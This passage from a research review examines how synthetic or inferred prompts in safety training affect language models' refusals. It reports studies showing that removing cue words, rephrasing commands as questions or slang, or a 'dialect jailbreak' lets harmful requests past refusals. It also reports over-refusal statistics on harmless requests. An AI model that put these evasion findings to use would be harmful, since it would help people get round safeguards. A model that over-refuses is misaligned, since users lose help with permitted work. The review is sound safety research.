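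The gap was wider on IFEval, where SafeLM scored 13.1% and the baseline 27.4% under strict scoring. Li, Tang and colleagues blame "severe overrefusal", but they don't report how many of the failures were refusals. The two models had also learned to follow instructions from different datasets, which could explain much of the gap. It is also very unlikely that SafeLM refused most requests, because its answers to the Alpaca requests beat reference answers from an older OpenAI model 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the baseline.

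The results of the two sampled tests can both be right. Maini and colleagues used requests that look harmful and compared models that had the same training after pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues used ordinary requests, but their models differed in almost everything except size. For example, SafeLM was pretrained on six times as much text. Li, Tang and colleagues' test is therefore better evidence that SafeLM refuses some ordinary requests than that RefuseWeb causes those refusals.

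In the timing study's more controlled comparison, models given the safety data from the start or after 20% of pretraining complied with slightly more Alpaca requests under standard sampling than models given it later or never. With SafeBeam, the models given the data earlier refused slightly more often than the others. So the safety data as a whole did not make models noticeably more reluctant to answer ordinary requests under standard sampling, though the rephrased pages could have offset RefuseWeb's own effect.

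Over-refusal can also come from how the refusals in the training data are written. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training responses that state a refusal, explain the reason, or do both. After fine-tuning on 256 safety examples with both parts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are written to resemble dangerous ones. With only the explanations, it answered 71%. The model trained on both parts complied with 2% of the requests in each of two harmful test sets, and the model trained on explanations alone complied with 2% and 6%.

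RefuseWeb's refusals have both parts, so more realistic requests might not fully fix SafeLM's over-refusal. The requests still matter, because refusals can spread to harmless prompts that the model represents much like harmful ones (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). *Refuse without Refusal* also used fine-tuning in its experiments, and the format could matter less when refusals are a small part of pretraining.

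### Inferring questions to train a detector

Many companies use separate models, called guardrails, to check what goes into or comes out of their chatbots. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) built one at IBM to detect health advice, good or bad, in a chatbot's answers. The available datasets of health advice came from sources such as medical papers and online health communities. But the detector would have to classify text from a language model, and developers rarely have labelled examples of such text before a product is in use.

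Cheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a human-written text and asked, "What question did the user ask to generate the following text". The model then answered its own question, and this new answer became a training example.

The inferred questions are not very convincing. A sentence about what Georgian public health specialists should prioritise for HIV patients became "What should Georgian public health specialists working in the HIV field prioritize?" In the other two published examples, the question is unrelated to the text. In one, a sentence about monitoring a drug-resistant bacterium is paired with a question about the benefits of oral chemotherapy programmes. Either the model generated unrelated questions or the rows in the published table are mixed up.

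A bad question does less damage here than in refusal training because the detector is trained on the answers, not the questions. The answers are realistic in one important respect, since a language model wrote them and the detector will also check machine-written text in use. This is why backprompting, unlike back-translation, discards the human text.

However, Cheng and colleagues go further and describe the answers as distributed like those in deployment. This would be true only if the questions matched too. Let p(x) be how often users send the prompt x, and f(y|x) the probability that the chatbot answers it with y. The share of answers that are y is then

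Σ p(x) f(y|x)

where the sum runs over all prompts. Using a similar language model gets f roughly right, but the inferred questions replace p(x) with a different distribution. Someone who describes a rash and asks what to do is presumably more likely to get advice than someone who asks about HIV policy in Georgia. If the inferred questions contain too few messages about rashes, the training data will contain too few of the answers that they prompt.

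### How often the label changed

Cheng and colleagues labeled the new answers instead of assuming they had the same labels as the original texts. They started with 6,147 texts that contained health advice, but only 2,343 of the new answers (38%) received that label, so keeping the original labels would have mislabeled most of them.

They assigned new labels by sorting the answers with an existing classifier and grouping similar ones into clusters. A person labelled the most central answer in each cluster, and the rest of the cluster received the same label. In checks of what appear to be 40 answers per dataset, 87.5% to 100% of the labels were correct.

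The same problem could affect RefuseWeb, where a request gets a refusal because of the page it came from. Its labels probably change less often, because the instructions explicitly require a problematic request. But Maini and colleagues don't report checking how many requests deserved a refusal, which they could have estimated reasonably well by hand-labelling a few hundred dialogues.

### The detector on real output

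Cheng and colleagues trained their detector in two stages. The first combined human-written health texts with synthetic answers on general subjects, and the second used only synthetic answers derived from health advice. They tested it on HeAL, a benchmark of 402 texts for recognising health advice, and on 5,000 samples from IBM's production data.

| Training data | Accuracy on HeAL | Accuracy on production data | False alarms on production data |
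| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written texts only | 81.3% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Synthetic answers only | 82.1% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| First stage only | 75.6% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| Both stages | 85.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

On HeAL, the two-stage detector classified 15 more texts correctly than GPT-4o, which scored 81.6%. The difference is significant only at the 90% level. The detector missed more of the 241 texts that contained advice (36, against 16 for GPT-4o), but scored higher overall because it raised fewer false alarms (23, against 58).

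The detector with only the first stage of training was the worst of the four on HeAL but had the highest accuracy on production data. The main reason is probably that health advice makes up 60% of HeAL but only 8 of the 5,000 production samples, so accuracy in production depends almost entirely on avoiding false alarms. A developer who chose the two-stage detector for its HeAL score would have had about 143 false alarms instead of 35.

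But accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that never reported health advice would have scored 99.84%, better than all four. The published error rates also imply that the first-stage detector missed three of the eight real cases of advice, while the two-stage detector missed none. Eight cases are too few to show which detector is better.

The false alarms are more informative because there were thousands of chances to raise one. The false alarm rate was 3.9% after training on human-written texts and 2.5% after training only on synthetic answers. This is good evidence that machine-written examples help a detector used on machine-written text. But the samples came from a single continuous period, so the figures may not hold for other months.

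### The distance neither group measured

Neither Maini and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues measured how far their inferred requests were from real traffic. Cheng and colleagues did compare the synthetic answers with the original human texts using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. The average scores were about 81% to 82%, but BERTScore often gives high values even to unrelated English texts. The comparison also covers only the answers, so it doesn't show whether users would have asked the questions.

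Both groups could have begun to compare their inferred prompts with real ones. RefuseWeb is public, so anyone can compare its requests with the harmful messages in WildChat. Matching the two sets by subject first would keep a classifier from separating them by topic alone. WildChat might have too few messages about fraud or hacking for more than a rough comparison of how openly people state their purpose. IBM had a better opportunity if its production records included the users' prompts, because Cheng and colleagues could then have compared their inferred questions with the prompts behind the 5,000 samples, including the eight that led to health advice.

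## Whether refusals learned on one kind of request hold for another

Unrealistic training prompts matter for safety only if they change which real requests a model refuses. One account is that refusal training teaches the model to refuse anything that resembles the harmful requests in its training data. Another is that the model already understands requests by the end of pretraining and only has to learn how an assistant responds to harmful ones.

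Suppose a model is trained to refuse a request for help putting a card skimmer on a petrol pump. If it then refuses requests because they resemble that one, it might turn away a driver worried about skimmers and help a thief who is less open about his purpose. The phrasing of the training request should hardly matter if the model can already infer what people want.

Neither account is right on its own. Models recognise most harmful requests even in unfamiliar wording, but they often answer them anyway.

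### Harmless content that triggers refusals

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, define refusal triggers as the harmless parts of a harmful training request. Their example is a request for help with a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Making a video, endorsing a product and asking "Can you help me" are all harmless, but training pairs each with a refusal.

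Xue and colleagues tested whether models refuse a request after its harm is removed. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless request three times, with each version less similar to the original than the last. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused these requests, before and after fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and helpful answers.

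| Harmless request | Refused before | Refused after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in different words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Any number of details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

This is strong evidence that refusals spread to harmless requests, but they seem to follow the content more than the wording. Putting a request in different words lowered the refusal rate by less than a percentage point, while dropping details lowered it by up to 26. A developer who made inferred prompts sound more natural without changing what they were about might therefore do little to reduce over-refusal. (GPT-4o wrote all the versions, so they may have shared a style that real users would not.)

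Xue and colleagues' remedy is to train on the harmless versions too, paired with helpful answers. They compared adding 248 of these to the refusal training data with adding about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The model trained with Alpaca refused 57.2% of the prompts in Koala, a set of harmless chat requests, while the model trained with the 248 matched requests refused 21.1%. The second model's rate of harmful compliance was slightly higher on one benchmark, at 8.0% compared with 1.4%, but both rates were far below the 85.7% before training.

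Xue and colleagues write that their remedy brought refusals below the level before training, but in this test refusals stayed above that level on all five sets of harmless requests, including Koala, where they had started at 5%. The comparison with Alpaca also makes their results look too good, because the Alpaca model refused 95.8% of school maths problems, so its training was probably poorly balanced.

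A fairer comparison uses the rewritten versions as the harmless training data. When one detail was removed from each, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. Harmless examples therefore seem to work best when they closely match the harmful ones. A developer could generate such examples from RefuseWeb's requests without real traffic, but they would help only with requests similar to those in the training data.

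### Cue words in safety datasets

Standard safety datasets use a narrow vocabulary. AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the benchmarks on which RefuseWeb reduced harmful compliance, rely heavily on words and phrases that make bad intent obvious, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". They are also repetitive. In AdvBench, for example, more than 70% of requests have a similarity score above 0.9 with another request, and more than 11% are near-duplicates, with a score above 0.99.

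When researchers removed the cue words from harmful requests but kept the aims, the average rate at which several models complied rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 81% on HarmBench. The rewriting changed more than the vocabulary, so the cue words may not explain the whole rise. The result is also only indirect evidence about training, because the developers of many of these models keep their safety data private. But it strengthens the case against using these benchmarks to judge how models handle indirect requests.

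Google DeepMind researchers found in 2024 that models which refused a set of harmful requests still complied with some natural questions inferred from answers.

### The same request in different forms

People phrase requests in many ways without trying to get around refusals. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether grammar alone affects refusals. They had a model rewrite 100 harmful commands in seven other forms, including questions and statements, and gave each version to 16 open models ten times. A model counted as failing on a request if any of its ten answers was harmful. Every model failed more often on its worst form than on commands, by 15 to 71 percentage points.

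Counting the worst of ten answers makes the effect look larger. For Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 60 points with ten answers but 24 with one. Some rewrites may also have changed the request, since a question about how people did something in the past can be a question about history.

Klerings and colleagues then checked whether the models had failed to detect the harm. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to separate harmful commands from harmless ones. It was right about 70% of the time, and did about as well on the other grammatical forms. The models' ability to detect harm therefore doesn't seem to depend on grammar, although 70% is not very high when guessing would give 50%.

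In Gemma 2 2B, the study also found an internal feature associated with commands. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse every harmful request it had answered before, while strengthening random features made it refuse about 18% of them. Weakening the command feature produced harmful answers to only 8 of the 100 commands. The grammatical form contributes to the decision to refuse, but the model can usually still refuse without it.

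Training data may be the cause. In the data for three families of open models, between 59% and 87% of the English prompts ended in a command, depending on the stage of training. To test this, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on ordinary instructions plus a small share of safety examples. The harmful requests in these examples were commands in one version and a mixture of forms in another. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

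| Form of test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Refusals learned on commands partly carried over to questions. Mixing the forms in the training data closed most of the gap but caused more failures on commands. Klerings and colleagues report that the worst failure rate fell from 85% to 8%, but those figures cover one form that the table leaves out. Across all forms, the worst rate fell from 85% to 23%. They suspect that commands became a weak point because the training data now had fewer refusals of commands, while most ordinary instructions were still commands.

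This is good evidence that the form of training prompts affects refusals of real requests. It also suggests that developers should add variety to the existing examples instead of replacing them. Klerings and colleagues did not measure how often real users phrase requests as commands, so the size of the mismatch in practice is unknown.

Slang can make a model more likely to fulfill unsafe requests too. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) rewrites a set of unsafe commands in 20 styles, including slang, questions, misspellings, foreign languages and ciphers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 fulfilled 17.0% of the original commands, 26.1% of the slang versions, and 13.4% on average across the styles. Slang had the highest rate of any style, so misspellings can't have had a larger effect. The average is less informative because an answer to a request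 in cipher counts as a refusal if it isn't in the same cipher.

The evidence on dialect is mixed. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two models, Qwen and Gemma, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and asked for a short response to each. They wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. Qwen never refused. Gemma gave evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt, to 95 sentences when the instruction was in standard English, 116 when it was in African American English and 16 when it was in Singlish.

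Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak" that almost eliminates refusals compared with prompts in which users stated their race. When the user said he was Black, for example, Gemma gave evasive replies to 630 of the requests. Compared with plain standard English, African American English slightly increased the number of evasive replies and Singlish reduced it. The experiment used only one wording for each dialect, so a particular phrase could be responsible for these differences. The requests, which were unfinished sentences, were also not harmful, so the experiment mainly measures over-refusal.

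Refusals can also depend on how much a request reveals. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, rewrote requests for help with research misconduct and gave them to eight models. Stating the facts that the user wanted to conceal raised refusals from 49% to 65%, and stating the user's motive raised them from 55% to 63%. Inferred prompts tend to state such details explicitly, so a test using them would probably overstate how often a model refuses real requests.

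Their largest effect came from turning commands into questions about whether an action was acceptable, which raised refusals from 52% to 88%. But a user who asks whether leaving out data is acceptable wants a judgement rather than the finished document that the command requested. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of grammar, and it doesn't contradict Klerings and colleagues, whose questions still asked for the harmful information.

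Rewording sometimes makes little difference. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that models refused the same requests more often when told that they came from a lawyer or a supreme court. The statement about the lawyer increased refusals by both Llama and Apertus. Rewording it hardly changed Llama's refusals (11 and 12 out of 200 requests) but raised Apertus's from 34 to 57.

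None of these experiments varied only the length of a request, although length is one of the clearest differences between inferred prompts and real ones.

### Refusals learned without any requests

The best evidence that models already understand requests comes from fine-tuning base models on the assistant's answers alone, without the prompts. An, Kim and Kim (2024) call this Response Tuning in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. The resulting models could still follow instructions. Human raters found 97% of one Llama 3.1 model's answers acceptable, compared with 99% when training included the prompts.

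An and colleagues then added refusals to the answers, again leaving out the requests. The table shows how often four models refused harmful requests from four test sets. Each figure is an average over three collections of ordinary training answers, and "with refusals" means 500 refusals added to 1,000 ordinary answers.

| Model | Answers only, no refusals | Answers only, with refusals | Prompts and answers, with refusals |
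| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 73% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 52% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 43% | 82% |

Averaged over the four models, adding refusals without requests raised the refusal rate from 29% to 61%, while adding them with requests raised it from 25% to 85%. The increase was therefore about half as large without requests. An and colleagues conclude that refusal rates without requests approach those with them, which is fair for Gemma 2 9B but not for Mistral.

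Including the requests in training also helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It produced many more correct refusals, and the average refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest was 19% after both kinds of training.

Some of what the models learned from the refusals alone must have come from the explanations in them. In one refusal, for instance, the assistant says it can't give instructions for committing a crime, from which the model can learn when to decline. RefuseWeb's refusals also give reasons, which could make up for some of the weaknesses in its requests. But learning from refusals alone can give uneven results. One Gemma 2 9B model trained without requests refused 84% of AdvBench but only 30% of another test set, MaliciousInstruct. When trained with requests, it refused 99% and 98%.

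Leaving out the request is also different from inferring an unrealistic one, because only the inferred request can teach the model that petrol pumps are a reason to refuse. Response Tuning is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse many harmful requests without realistic prompts, but it doesn't show that unrealistic prompts do no damage.

Later work supports the view that much of the problem lies in how models respond. *Refuse without Refusal* also found that wording the refusal statement in 15 different ways, from formal to sympathetic, reduced over-refusal somewhat, but less than leaving the statement out. Humpback also tended to respond cautiously to sensitive prompts without deliberate refusal training.

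Meguimtsop and Acuna offer more direct evidence that models can recognise a problem and still help. When asked whether a request involved misconduct, the eight models answered yes for 91% of the most covert requests, but they refused only 33% of those requests when given them as tasks. The 91% overstates how well the models recognise misconduct, because they also answered yes for about a quarter of the harmless requests. And because the question and the task came in separate conversations, a model may not have considered misconduct at all while doing the task.

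Telling the models to assess each request for misconduct before answering closed much of this gap without any new training prompts. The refusal rate across all the misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, while the rate for harmless requests rose only from 2% to 6%. The instruction worked much better for some models than others. On the most covert requests, DeepSeek V3.2's refusal rate rose from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 5.6% to 31.1%.

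### Synthetic training and real traffic

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that check conversations with Claude for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them largely on text that language models generated from a written set of rules. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the version Anthropic described in 2025 raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic later reported that a newer version had a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

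These results are encouraging because they show that a safeguard trained on synthetic prompts need not block many ordinary requests. They are weaker evidence about harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because such requests are a small part of traffic. Suppose one conversation in 200 touched on hazardous chemistry or biology, and the classifiers wrongly blocked half of these. The overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.25 points, even though the model would become much less useful to chemistry students.

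A refusal rate on general traffic also doesn't reveal how many harmful requests get through.

OpenAI's test of safe-completions used a more relevant sample. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's production traffic, more than half of them about illicit behaviour. The prompts had the wording of real requests, but selecting for safety made their mix different from that of ordinary traffic.

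### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse requests that seemed to be for advice on wrongdoing. With safe-completion training, what a model may say depends mainly on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, it can give a general overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which a reasoning model consulted the written policy before answering. These examples omit the policy text, so the model has to learn to recall the rules itself. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives the reward that combines safety and helpfulness.

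Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 of the production prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. The share of answers they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

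Safety scores from an automated grader improved mainly on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Scores on openly malicious prompts were about the same overall, but fell slightly on those about illicit behaviour. The improvement was larger between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, at 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those models differ in much more than their safety training.

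Safe-completion training should make a developer less dependent on correct labels, because nobody has to decide in advance that a question deserves a refusal. Ordinary refusal data would pair the question about what an extremist group tells its recruits with a refusal. Under the new reward, a factual answer that would suit a student or a content moderator could score well for both safety and helpfulness. This depends on whether the grader can tell such an answer from propaganda.

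The method depends just as much on the range of training prompts. If they include no terse or indirect requests, the model never receives a low reward for answering one dangerously. It might still apply the policy correctly to such requests, because it has learned to reason about its answer before giving it. The results on dual-use prompts suggest that such reasoning helps when a user's purpose is unclear.

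The wording of a request still matters, because OpenAI's policy calls for refusing a request that states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information itself would be allowed. Yuan and colleagues gave both matched models the same amount of safety training and changed only the method, so their experiment doesn't show how either method would perform with less realistic prompts.
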